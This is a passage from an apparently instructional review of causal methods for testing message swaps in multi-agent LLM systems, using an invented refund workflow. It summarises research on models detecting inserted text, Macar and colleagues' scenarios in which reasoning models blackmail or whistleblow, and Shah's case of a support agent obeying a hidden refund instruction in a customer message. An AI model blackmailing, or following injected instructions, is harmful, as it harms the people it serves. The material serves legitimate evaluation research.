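For the refund system, let the abstraction be whether the message hedges. Suppose the sender hedges in 20% of messages about 12-day-old purchases and 40% of messages about 45-day-old ones. We can model this with a random number between 0 and 1, where the sender hedges whenever the number is below the relevant rate. If the base message hedges, the number is below 0.2 and so also below 0.4, which means the new message should hedge too. If the base message is plain, the number is between 0.2 and 1, and the new message should hedge with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, the chance that the number is below 0.4. The experimenter then runs the sender on the 45-day receipt and picks a hedged or plain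 message accordingly.

Across all base messages, 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40% of the new messages contain a hedge, which is the sender's normal rate for 45-day-old purchases. Pona and colleagues prove that, averaged over the randomness, their method's counterfactual texts always have the same distribution as the model's ordinary outputs on the changed input.

The third step is close to sampling the sender and keeping suitable texts, so it needs more samples but no access to the model's scores. The method preserves whatever the abstraction records, so the abstraction should contain only the features that should stay the same, such as the product, the scratch and the hedging. An experimenter who wants to change the date has to leave it out of the abstraction.

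In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL's activations to make biographies of men more like biographies of women. They used 250 biographies and checked whether each person's profession stayed the same. In another, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment, had a model continue the text, and checked whether the emotion stayed the same. They identified professions and emotions with trained classifiers, then repeated both experiments with categories that a language model proposed. The table shows how often the most likely category changed.

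| Text and category | Model | Token-level method | Abstract method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | GPT-2 XL | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, proposed categories | GPT-2 XL | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, emotion | GPT-2 XL | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, emotion | Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, proposed categories | GPT-2 XL | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, proposed categories | Llama-3.2-1B | 67% | 41% |

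The abstract method did better every time, but the test favours it because the same categories were used to choose and score the texts. The emotion classifier also made many mistakes, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the profession classifier. A text could therefore keep its emotion label even though its emotion had changed.

A comparison of embeddings didn't depend on these categories. Counterfactuals of the same text were more similar to each other under the abstract method in 72% to 82% of cases. This shows that the method is consistent, although similarity to the original text would matter more for a message swap. Pona and colleagues also checked whether preserving professions had undone the change of gender, and found similar proportions of male and female pronouns with both methods.

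### Varying content and wording together

Whichever method the experimenter uses, a single pair of messages shows the effect of the date in only one wording. A *two-by-two design* crosses two contents with two wordings. In the refund example, this requires four messages about the kettle: a plain and a hedged one for 12 days, and a plain and a hedged one for 45 days. The invented receiver grants refunds at these rates:

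| | Plain | Hedged | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (12 days) | 96% | 78% | −18 points |
| No (45 days) | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| **Effect of content** | **92 points** | **68 points** | **−24 points** |

The content effect is the refund rate for "yes" minus the rate for "no". It is 96 − 4 = 92 points in plain wording and 78 − 10 = 68 points in hedged wording. The 24-point difference is an *interaction*, meaning the effect of the date depends on the wording.

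The content effect is 92 points without hedging and 68 points with it, which averages to 80 when the two wordings are weighted equally. You can't tell from this average alone that hedging makes the receiver less sensitive to the date, or what the effect would be if the shop told the sender to hedge every message. If the sender hedges one message in five for both dates, the average effect is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 68 = 87.2 points.

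The average effect of hedging is even more misleading. Hedging makes customers who are entitled to refunds less likely to get them and customers who aren't entitled more likely to. Averaging these opposite effects gives −6 points, which looks like a slight drop in everyone's chances.

Replacing a plain "yes" with a hedged "no" would lower the refund rate by 86 points, which differs from the effect of changing only the content, whether the wording is kept plain or hedged.

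With 100 runs per message, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points for the average content effect and ±11 points for the interaction. The interaction's interval is always twice as wide in this design, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs. The estimated interaction here is 24 points, so its interval still excludes zero.

### When new content needs a new form

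Some contents can't be expressed in the same surface form. A message that says "The shop has no record of this order" can't also give a purchase date. A recommendation to refuse a refund normally needs a reason, and perhaps an apology, while a recommendation to grant one may need neither. Removing the reason from the refusal would make the two messages the same length but leave the refusal unusually abrupt.

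Sometimes the experimenter can add matching sentences. For example, the late message can include "This is outside the 30-day limit" and the other "This is within the 30-day limit". The two messages then have nearly the same length and structure. But both now also contain a conclusion, so the test measures the combined effect of the date and the conclusion.

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes tests for whether a concept can be isolated. The researcher collects pairs of texts that are meant to differ only in the concept, gives them to a language model, and computes the difference in activations for each pair. If the concept is separable, a few directions should account for most of these differences, and random halves of the pairs should give similar directions. The researcher then checks whether movement along these directions correlates with changes in length, sentiment or topic.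 If the tests fail, the researcher should conclude that the concept can't be isolated with that model and those pairs.

An experimenter can run a simpler version of the last check directly on the messages. If every late message is ten words longer than its counterpart, the comparison can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the extra words.

### Adjusting for differences in form

If the form changes, researchers can also measure the differences and adjust for them statistically. Social scientists have the same problem when they study text as a treatment, for example when they ask which features make a public comment seem civil. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates the texts and estimates the effect.

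They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They select a feature related to the concept and increase it by different amounts while the model writes. Because this may not change the text as intended, they then measure how strongly the feature appears in it. Another language model rates each text for coherence. Features in the middle layers gave the best combination of a steady response and coherent text in all three models they tested.

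Steering one feature usually changes others, so the estimate needs to control for the rest of the text. Feldman and colleagues predict each dimension of the text's embedding from the level of the feature, subtract the prediction, and use what remains as the control. They don't use the full embedding because it also contains the feature under study, and can predict almost perfectly which texts have a high level of it. Controlling for it would leave no texts with the same embedding but different levels of the feature to compare.

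They prove a limit on the error of this approach under four assumptions:

- The outcome depends on the text only through the target feature and other features that the full embedding captures.
- For every value of the controls, both high and low levels of the target feature remain possible.
- Among texts with the same controls, the distributions of the other features at high and low levels are at most a distance δ apart.
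- A change of one unit in the other features changes the average outcome by at most L.

The error in the estimated effect is then at most 2Lδ. We can apply this to the refund messages without any adjustment. Suppose an experiment uses equal numbers of both dates, and hedges 20% of the "yes" messages and 50% of the "no" messages. Then δ is 0.3, and L is 0.18 because hedging changes the refund rate by at most 18 points. The error is therefore at most 2 × 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 11 points. The actual error is 1.8 points, because the observed refund rates of 92.4% and 7% differ by 85.4 points, while the true effect averaged over all the messages is 92 − 0.35 × 24 = 83.6 points.

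To test the method, Feldman and colleagues started from 300 texts in each of three datasets and generated 607,500 steered texts. They compared texts in the top and bottom fifths for the target feature, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Subtracting the predictions from the embeddings substantially reduced the bias and the typical size of the errors.

However, no reader or receiving model responded to these texts, and the simulated outcomes depended on the adjusted embeddings. This favours the method, because the adjustment can remove differences between the groups that matter, and in the simulation those differences couldn't affect the outcome. For example, if late messages hedge more often, subtracting each group's average from the embeddings hides the extra hedging, and a linear analysis with these controls will attribute its effect to the date.

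Feldman and colleagues also prove that no adjustment is needed if all the other features have the same distribution in both groups. Using the same mix of plain and hedged wordings for both dates meets this condition for hedging.

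## Checking that the receiver treats the new message as ordinary

A replacement message can have the right date and almost the same wording as the original, and still be one the receiver would never get in normal use. If the receiver refuses the refund, it may be reacting to something odd about the message rather than the date. The experimenter therefore needs to check how ordinary the new message is, both for the sender that supposedly wrote it and for the receiver.

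### Three meanings of "in distribution"

Researchers call a text *in distribution* if it is the kind of text a system normally produces or reads. For a replacement message, this can mean three things:

- The sender could write this text in this run, given this customer's claim and receipt.
- The sender could write this text in some run, for some customer.
- The receiver could meet this text together with everything else it sees in this run.

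A message copied from a source run is one the sender can write, because the sender wrote it in that run. The sender usually wouldn't write it in the base run, but this isn't a flaw in the experiment, since an intervention is meant to give the message a value it wouldn't otherwise have.

The receiver's reaction depends more on how the text fits with its other information. Let w stand for what the receiver sees apart from the message, and c for the sender's complete input. In normal use, the probability that the receiver finds message m alongside w is

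P(m | w) = Σ_c P(m | c) · P(c | w).

If the receiver sees only the message and its fixed instructions, w contains nothing about the claim. The formula then gives the frequency of the message across all runs, so any message from the log is ordinary for the receiver. If the receiver sees everything the sender saw, only one c is possible, and the formula reduces to the probability that the sender would write m in this run. A receiver that sees the receipt but not the customer's e-mail is between these two cases.

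| Replacement for the kettle message | Could the sender write it in this run? | Could the sender write it in some run? | Is it ordinary for the receiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sample that gives 12 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp message, and the receiver sees nothing else | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp message, and the receiver also sees the kettle receipt | No | Yes | No |
| The kettle message with 45 days, and the receiver sees nothing else | Only by mistake | Yes | Yes |
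| The kettle message with 45 days, and the receiver also sees the 12-day receipt | Only by mistake | Yes | Rarely |
| "PURCHASE AGE: 45 D", and the receiver sees nothing else | No | No | No |

### Contradictions with other information

Suppose that in a variant of the invented system, the receiver gets the receipt as well as the message. The receiver grants 96% of refunds when both give 12 days, 4% when both give 45 days, and 40% when the message gives 45 days and the receipt gives 12. Changing only the message lowers the refund rate by 56 points, but this figure doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the new date and how much to the contradiction between the message and the receipt.

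The experimenter could also change the date on the receipt to match the message's 45 days. This removes the contradiction, but the receiver can then take the date from the receipt, so a refusal no longer shows that the message influenced it. Hiding the receipt isolates the message's effect, but the shop doesn't run a system in which the receiver can't see the receipt. The experimenter could instead use only claims whose receipts show no date, perhaps because the photo is blurred. Nothing then contradicts the message, but the results may not apply to other claims.

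An experimenter can also reasonably leave the contradiction in place and report the result as the receiver's behaviour when its sources disagree. The shop may well want to know this, because senders sometimes misread receipts. But the result is a different quantity from the effect of the date in ordinary messages.

### Ranking a message by its probability

If the experimenter can obtain the sender's token probabilities, they can compare the new message with messages the sender writes itself. They run the sender 99 times on the same input, compute the log-probability the sender assigns to each of those messages and to the new one, and rank all 100. If the new message came from the same distribution, every rank would be equally likely, so it would be among the five lowest only 5% of the time. With 50 edited messages, each ranked against its own 99 samples, about five should land in the lowest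 tenth, and if 20 do, the edits are unusual for this sender.

Scoring the message with the original 12-day receipt in the input tests whether the sender could write it in this run, so a message with a late date should score badly. It is usually more useful to edit the receipt to 45 days and test whether the sender could write the message for a customer with that receipt.

Longer messages have lower log-probabilities, so the experimenter should compare messages of similar length. A very high log-probability can also be a warning sign. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but this happens about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary sequence has around ten tails. Similarly, a message made entirely of the sender's most probable words may be blander than anything it normally writes.

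A single strange word can also be hard to detect from the log-probability of the whole message. Suppose the sender would almost always write "12" at some point in the message, and would write "45" there with a probability of one in a million. Replacing "12" with "45" lowers the message's log-probability by ln(1,000,000), or about 14. If the log-probabilities of ordinary messages have a standard deviation of 15, the edited message will not stand out. The experimenter should therefore check the probabilities of the changed words separately.

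Even a perfect score concerns only the sender. It reveals nothing about how the text fits with a receipt that only the receiver sees.

### Training a classifier to find the edits

The experimenter can train a classifier to tell natural messages from edited ones, then test it on new messages. This doesn't require the sender's probabilities. Both groups must have the same mix of contents, or the classifier may tell them apart by the date alone. The experimenter should give the classifier everything the receiver gets, including the receipt, so that it can detect contradictions as well as odd wording.

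The usual score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of edited messages correctly identified as edited and the share of natural messages correctly identified as natural. Random guessing scores 50% on average. With 200 test messages, half of them edited, it scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests.

A score near 50% doesn't guarantee that every edit is good. If one edited message in ten contains an obvious mistake and the rest are flawless, the best possible classifier identifies 10% of the edited messages and wrongly flags no natural ones. Its balanced accuracy is (10% + 100%) / 2 = 55%, which is within the range expected by chance. A weak classifier may also miss differences that the receiver responds to.

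The classifier may score highly by detecting a feature that doesn't affect the receiver, such as a double space, so a high score doesn't show that the experiment has failed. Identifying the feature is useful because the experimenter can often remove it.

### On-policy and off-policy sentences in reasoning traces

The best-known evidence that unnatural edits can distort results comes from reasoning traces. Macar and colleagues call an inserted text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it after the preceding text, and *off-policy* otherwise. They compared the two in their blackmail scenario, with four reasoning models, and in a similar whistleblowing scenario.

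The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from threatening anyone, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate candidates at the chosen point and kept those close to the intended meaning, as measured by embeddings.

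The three kinds of off-policy sentence had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers chose the most influential positions in the trace or random ones.

They also used the text immediately around each insertion to classify whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or shifted its plan. The table leaves out acknowledgements, which make up the rest of each total, and includes a further test on maths problems.

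| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
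| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. Most of the difference came from more frequent acknowledgements. Plan shifts were only 3 to 5 points more common, so the immediate reactions don't explain why the final decisions differed so much. On maths problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context than a comment on a strategy does.

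They conclude that artificial edits can understate the causal influence of reasoning, because the edited text is unlike what the model would write. The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation, because resampled sentences also differ in where they can occur. Resampling can produce an expression of doubt only at points where the model is sometimes uncertain, and at those points a small change to the text may be enough to change its answer.

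Resampled sentences may also differ in content from handwritten ones. In one of the paper's examples, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a factual remark about who can start the shutdown, and the model carries on as before. In another, the model speculates that someone else might have the executive's passcode, the resampled sentence notes that this is speculative, and the model moves on to a different plan. The resampled sentence fits its context better, but it is also a more specific objection to a weaker idea.

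Two of the paper's comparisons narrow down the explanation. Sentences from the same model's other traces matched its style but worked no better than handwritten ones, so a familiar style is not enough. The researchers also had an agent with access to log-probabilities write sentences, and these had weaker effects than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that matching the distribution matters more than raw token probability. We would expect the same result if the important difference were in what the sentences said.

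A stricter test would use only positions where the model sometimes produces the intended meaning, and would match the on-policy and off-policy sentences for length, specificity and what they object to. If the on-policy sentences still had larger effects, being on-policy would be the more likely cause.

The same problem can arise in the refund system. The sender's natural messages about late purchases may add "outside the refund period", while edited messages with only the number changed don't. If the natural messages lead to more refusals, the reason may be the extra phrase rather than their naturalness. The experimenter can compare natural and edited messages that make the same statements.

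### Whether models recognise inserted text

A model that recognises a text as artificial may respond to that fact instead of the content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using *prefilling*, where a researcher writes part of a model's output and the model continues as if it had written that part itself.

They used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted an argument for or against the model's usual answer, either in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

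The researchers measured two outcomes. *Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. *Resistance* means that it moves away from the position in the inserted text. When the inserted reasoning argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions with no false positives (a balanced accuracy of 67.6%). It resisted in 48.6% of cases.

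Detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all eight models and all conditions, with a correlation of 0.08. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 28% of trials and detected it without resisting in 4%.

Detection and resistance seem to depend on different features of the text. Having another model reword the insertion multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7 but had little effect on its resistance. Its odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the text argued against its preference than when the text argued for it. A model can therefore resist because it disagrees with the text, without recognising anything artificial. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate these two causes of resistance.

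Measured detection rates depend partly on how the researcher tests for detection. In a comparison on Claude Opus 4.5 with inserted reasoning, balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 96% when the model could reason before answering. Balanced accuracy fell in every condition when the question didn't mention tampering.

Imitating the model's normal answers made the insertions much harder to detect. When the writer of the inserted text could see five of Claude Opus 4.5's answers, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for an earlier reply. Resistance also fell, but less. For a message swap, this suggests giving a rewriting model several of the sender's real messages as examples.

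### Formatting artefacts

Some of the clues came from metadata rather than the text's meaning or style. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models complete agent runs and asked whether they had written them. When Inspect, the evaluation software, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it could attach a tag containing an encoded message identifier. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tag, but the model received it. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it had not written the messages.

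Removing the tags shifted the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points for chat logs, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction for coding tasks. Experimenters should therefore compare the raw requests the receiver gets, not only the text on the screen. Replacement and original messages should also pass through the same software, so that any artefact it adds appears in both.

The quality of the work can also mislead a model about whether it did the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a coding run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and claimed to remember the whole thought process. Some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones, so their answers depended partly on whether the work had gone well.

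### Weaker results with open models

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were much less able to detect edits. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on exam questions in science, maths and other subjects. The researchers left half of the reasoning traces intact. In each of the others, they deleted the second half of the trace, substituted another model's reasoning, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

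Even when the models were warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, their accuracy was generally only a little above 50%, and often not significantly so. Without the warning, they performed at chance. When the models judged the reasoning while still working on the problem, accuracy was similar or lower. It fell below 50% when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

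The small samples may have hidden modest effects. The maths set had only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 65% would not differ significantly from chance. The other two sets had about 200 questions each, enough to distinguish accuracies above about 57% from chance.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, which are also open models, had detection rates close to zero. They could still notice a text that was strange enough. Gemma flagged 96% of insertions in exaggeratedly cute internet slang, compared with 1% of those in capital letters.

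The tasks also differed. An inserted argument for blockbusters contradicts a stable preference for indie games, which could lead the model to treat the argument as suspicious. There is no such conflict when the model receives another model's correct solution to an exam question.

Differences in the prompts are less likely to explain the gap. Napa and colleagues warned their models in advance and, for completed traces, gave them plenty of room to reason about possible changes. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the model had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with more room to reason, so the prompts should have favored the open models.

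Neither set of numbers can replace a test of the receiver used in the experiment. A negative result for one model also can't establish that a swap is valid, because the study of preferences found that models often changed course without detecting anything.

### Signs in the receiver's reply

The simplest check is to read what the receiver writes after the swap. The receiver may correct the date, remark that the records are inconsistent, or refuse to rely on the message. The experimenter should count such responses after unaltered messages too. If the receiver mentions an inconsistency in 3% of ordinary runs, a rate of 4% after the swap is weak evidence that the swap caused the increase.

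A receiver's failure to comment on a message is weak evidence that it treated the message as ordinary. Wang and colleagues examined 596 replies in which Claude Opus 4.5 resisted an insertion. In 40% of them, the model gave its usual answer without acknowledging the earlier position. A search for words such as "actually" or "wait" would miss these cases.

In a separate experiment, they replaced one reply in each of 198 conversations with text from other sources and tested 14 models. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an unrelated passage about the software LangChain. When asked about tampering, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability at 100 out of 100, but when told to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage.

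Removing the runs in which the receiver objects can also bias the result. In the invented variant where the message gives 45 days and the receipt gives 12, suppose 45 of 100 replies mention the discrepancy, and 36 of these grant the refund. Of the other 55, only 4 do. The refund rate is 40% overall, but 4 / 55 = 7% without the objections. That is close to the 4% for claims where both sources give 45 days, so the receiver would seem to follow the message and ignore the receipt. But the receipt often determined the decision in the runs the experimenter removed. It is better to keep all the runs, report the number of objections, and improve the replacement text before a new experiment.

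### Messages from another agent

In most of these experiments, the altered text appeared as the model's own earlier output. In a multi-agent system, the receiver gets the message as another component's output, so a style different from its own or a conclusion it would not have reached isn't enough to show that something is wrong.

Other clues do carry over. The receiver can detect a hidden tag, a contradiction with the receipt, or a change from the style of the sender's earlier messages. If it has access to the receipt, it may also ignore the message without saying so and work out the date itself, just as Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its preferred games.

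The conversation experiment by Wang and colleagues is somewhat closer to a message swap, because the models judged one reply against the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a randomly chosen replaced reply a higher tampering score than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Which model wrote the replacement made little difference. Several models gave slightly higher scores to replacements that had been paraphrased or that imitated another model's style, so paraphrasing and imitation may leave traces of their own.

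Napa and colleagues come closest to testing a model in the receiver's situation. In one condition, they told the model that another model had written the reasoning and asked whether anyone had changed it. On general exam questions, none of the four models' results differed significantly between this condition and the one where the model saw its own reasoning. This suggests that the models relied on general signs of faulty reasoning and not on knowledge of their own style. But the models were looking for edits and, unlike the receiver of a refund report, didn't have to act on what they read.

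An experimenter can test this directly by giving the receiver natural and edited messages with the same content, in the same context. After each decision, the experimenter asks the receiver whether the message came from the usual sender, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the decision. In an invented example, if the receiver answers "no" for 12 of 100 edited messages and 2 of 100 natural ones, its balanced accuracy is 55%. Comparing refund rates is more important. If natural and edited messages lead to refunds equally often, within a margin chosen beforehand, then editing hardly affects the outcome, even if the receiver can sometimes tell the difference.

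This comparison isn't possible for every swap. If the message gives 45 days and the receipt gives 12, the only natural examples of such a mismatch are the sender's own mistakes, and many of these might involve receipts that are also hard for the receiver to read.

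## Re-running the system after the swap

When the replacement message is ready, the experimenter puts it into the base run and lets the system continue. Because the models sample their words, a single continuation shows only one of many possible outcomes. The procedure therefore has to produce a distribution:

1. Record everything the receiver had in the base run: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the full message history, any stored memory, the model version and the sampling settings.
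2. Restore that state and replace the message.
3. Decide which other inputs and later steps will keep their recorded values.
4. Regenerate everything else K times and record each outcome.
5. Do the same K times with the original message, and compare the two distributions.

The fifth step is needed even though the log shows how the base run ended, because that run is only one draw. Suppose the kettle claim ended in a refusal, which happens in 4% of runs with the plain message. An experimenter who swaps in an equivalent paraphrase and gets 96 refunds in 100 runs might conclude that the new wording caused the refunds, but 100 runs with the original message would also have produced about 96.

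### Restoring the run

Some debugging tools record every unpredictable input to a program so that a developer can rerun the program exactly. Shah applies this idea to agents, where the unpredictable part is the model's output. Shah's tool records that output and reports how often the actions in a replay match the recorded ones. A low match rate may only reflect sampling, but it can also mean the recording left something out.

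A text log is often not enough to restore a run. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of how agents use resources, Liu and Li (2026) point out that systems can have hidden state, take irreversible actions and depend on outside services that change. Replaying such a system requires a snapshot of its environment.

For example, suppose the base run granted the kettle refund and the shop's database now marks the order as "refunded". A receiver that queries the live database in a re-run may refuse because of that status, whatever the message contains. If the payment tool is also live, 100 re-runs could pay the customer many times. The experimenter needs a simulated payment tool and a copy of the database from before the decision. A list of tool replies recorded in the base run may not be enough, because the new message can lead the receiver to make a query that isn't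 on the list.

### Freezing or regenerating later steps

In a system with several turns, the experimenter has to decide what happens to the steps between the message and the outcome. Let L stand for these steps and l for their recorded values. Regenerating them gives

P(Y | do(M = m'), c),

and freezing them gives

P(Y | do(M = m', L = l), c).

Comparing the regenerated distributions for two messages gives the *total effect* of the swap, including its effect through later steps. Comparing the frozen distributions gives a *controlled direct effect*, the message's influence when the later steps are held fixed.

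The two can differ greatly. Suppose the invented receiver can ask the sender one question before it decides, and the sender still has the 12-day receipt. With the original message, the refund rate is 96% whether or not the receiver asks. When the experimenter changes the message to 45 days, the receiver asks for confirmation in 30% of runs. In those runs, the sender answers that the purchase was 12 days ago, and the receiver grants 90% of refunds. In the other 70%, the receiver decides immediately and grants 4%. The overall rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 4 = 29.8%, so the total effect is a fall of about 66 percentage points.

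If an experimenter freezes the later steps, the measured effect depends on the log. If the receiver decided immediately in the base run, the refund rate falls 92 points to 4%. If the log contains a question and the answer "12 days", it falls 6 points to 90%.

The shop needs the total effect to know what a wrong date would do in practice. Freezing is better for studying how the receiver responds to a message in a particular conversation, and it takes less compute because the receiver makes only one decision per run. Freezing some later steps and regenerating others can create mismatches. For example, the receiver may ask a new question but get the sender's recorded answer, which may not fit.

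*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* includes both kinds of experiment, using free-text messages between language models. Two agents played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, choosing A or B in each round. In some games, each agent sent one sentence before every choice. The researchers measured how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next.

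They first compared complete games with and without messages. Then they took recorded games with messages, kept the history fixed, changed or removed only the latest message, and computed the probability of each action. The table shows how much messages reduced switching, in percentage points.

| Model | Complete games, messages against none | Frozen histories, partner's latest message against none |
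|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.94 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.43 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.40 |

For Granite, messages reduced switching in complete games from about 92% to about 18%, but changing only the latest message in a frozen history had almost no effect on switching. The paper suggests that the large effect depends on earlier messages, the agent's own statements or the accumulated interaction. However, the two columns differ in more than whether the history was frozen or regenerated. The complete games differ in every message, while the frozen histories differ in only one, and the second column reports switching probabilities instead of actual switches.

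Another test on frozen histories varied both the message and the partner's last action. For Gemma, replacing a message about mutual benefit with a self-interested one changed expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction when the partner had last played A, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction when the partner had last played B. An effect measured on one frozen history may therefore have the opposite direction in another history.

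"Frozen" can also refer to the steps before the edit. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied false claims by an agent that answered questions about proteins. After correcting a claim in the agent's record, they restored the context and memory from before that point and let the agent generate everything afterwards. They call this "frozen-context resampling". The earlier steps are the same in both runs, but the later steps can change, so the method measures a total effect.

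### Redrawing one step at a time

Developers often re-run an agent to find which step caused a failure. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

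Shah's tool treats the action at step k as a random draw from the model, given everything the agent has at that point. Two of its five operations, replacing a tool result and editing the history, can serve as message swaps. To find the cause of a failure, the tool keeps all earlier steps, resamples one action from the same model, and runs the agent forward K times.

Redrawing one step is a problem because it also redraws all the steps after it. In an invented example, a run with three steps ended badly. Only the second step affects the outcome, and it goes wrong 30% of the time.

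| Redrawn step | Bad outcomes in the new runs | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

Redrawing the lookup seems to prevent the failure as often as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent makes the decision again in both cases. Shah addresses this with the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, and redrawing later steps no longer prevents the failure.

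What the rule selects depends on the number of runs. If the confirmation had a real effect of 1 point, a small test would miss it and the rule would select the decision, while a very large test could detect it and lead the rule to select the confirmation. Looking at the size of each effect as well as its significance makes this mistake less likely.

The rule also can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only together. For this, Shah uses the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the probability of failure, taken over every order in which the recorded steps could be put in place.

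One of Shah's test systems fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The system fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09 if both steps are redrawn, 0.3 if one bad step is kept, and 1 if both are kept. Keeping both bad steps therefore raises the failure probability by 0.91, which is the total to be divided between them. A step adds 0.21 if it is the first to be kept and 0.70 if it is the second, for an average of 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Its estimates summed to 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

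Redrawing the steps separately gives a worse account of this system. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the probability of failure falls by 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the later step, although the failure required both steps.

Shah validated the method on simulated systems with known causes. This is a good way to check the estimators, but it doesn't show how often they find the right step in real agent runs. The Shapley calculation also requires a lot of computation for long runs, so the tool samples orders at random instead of trying them all.

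Resampling a message also can't show the effect of a detail that the sender never varies. If the sender writes "12 days" every time it reads the kettle receipt, redrawing its message never changes the date. The refund rate stays the same, and the message seems to have no effect, even if the receiver follows the date exactly. To measure the effect of the date, the experimenter has to set it to a value the sender wouldn't write.

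### Edits that rescue a run

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace steps with edited versions. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K = 3 small corrections, and the method tests whether each would turn the failure into a success. The step's responsibility score is

score = 1 if at least one of the K edits succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of maths, programming, web search and medical questions. A developer needs only one working correction to repair a run. But the score doesn't measure the effect of setting a value, because it takes the best result among several attempts.

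If the new runs are random and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.2 and K = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If the original step would have led to success in 40% of new runs, the edits have halved the success rate, but the step still receives full responsibility nearly half the time. Running the original step the same number of times would reveal this.

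The edits can also differ in content. Suppose the receiver wrongly refused the kettle claim after the hedged message. A model given information about the failure might generate "The customer bought the kettle 12 days ago" or "Approve this refund." If only the second works, the message step gets a score of 1, although changing the hedge had no effect. An experimenter who sets a value has to draw texts from an intervention kernel chosen beforehand and average their results, including those that don't work.

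Bonagiri and colleagues also gave the proposing model the correct answer and told it not to use the answer directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on the hard web search questions and by 6 points on the medical ones, so some of the repairs may have depended on having the answer.

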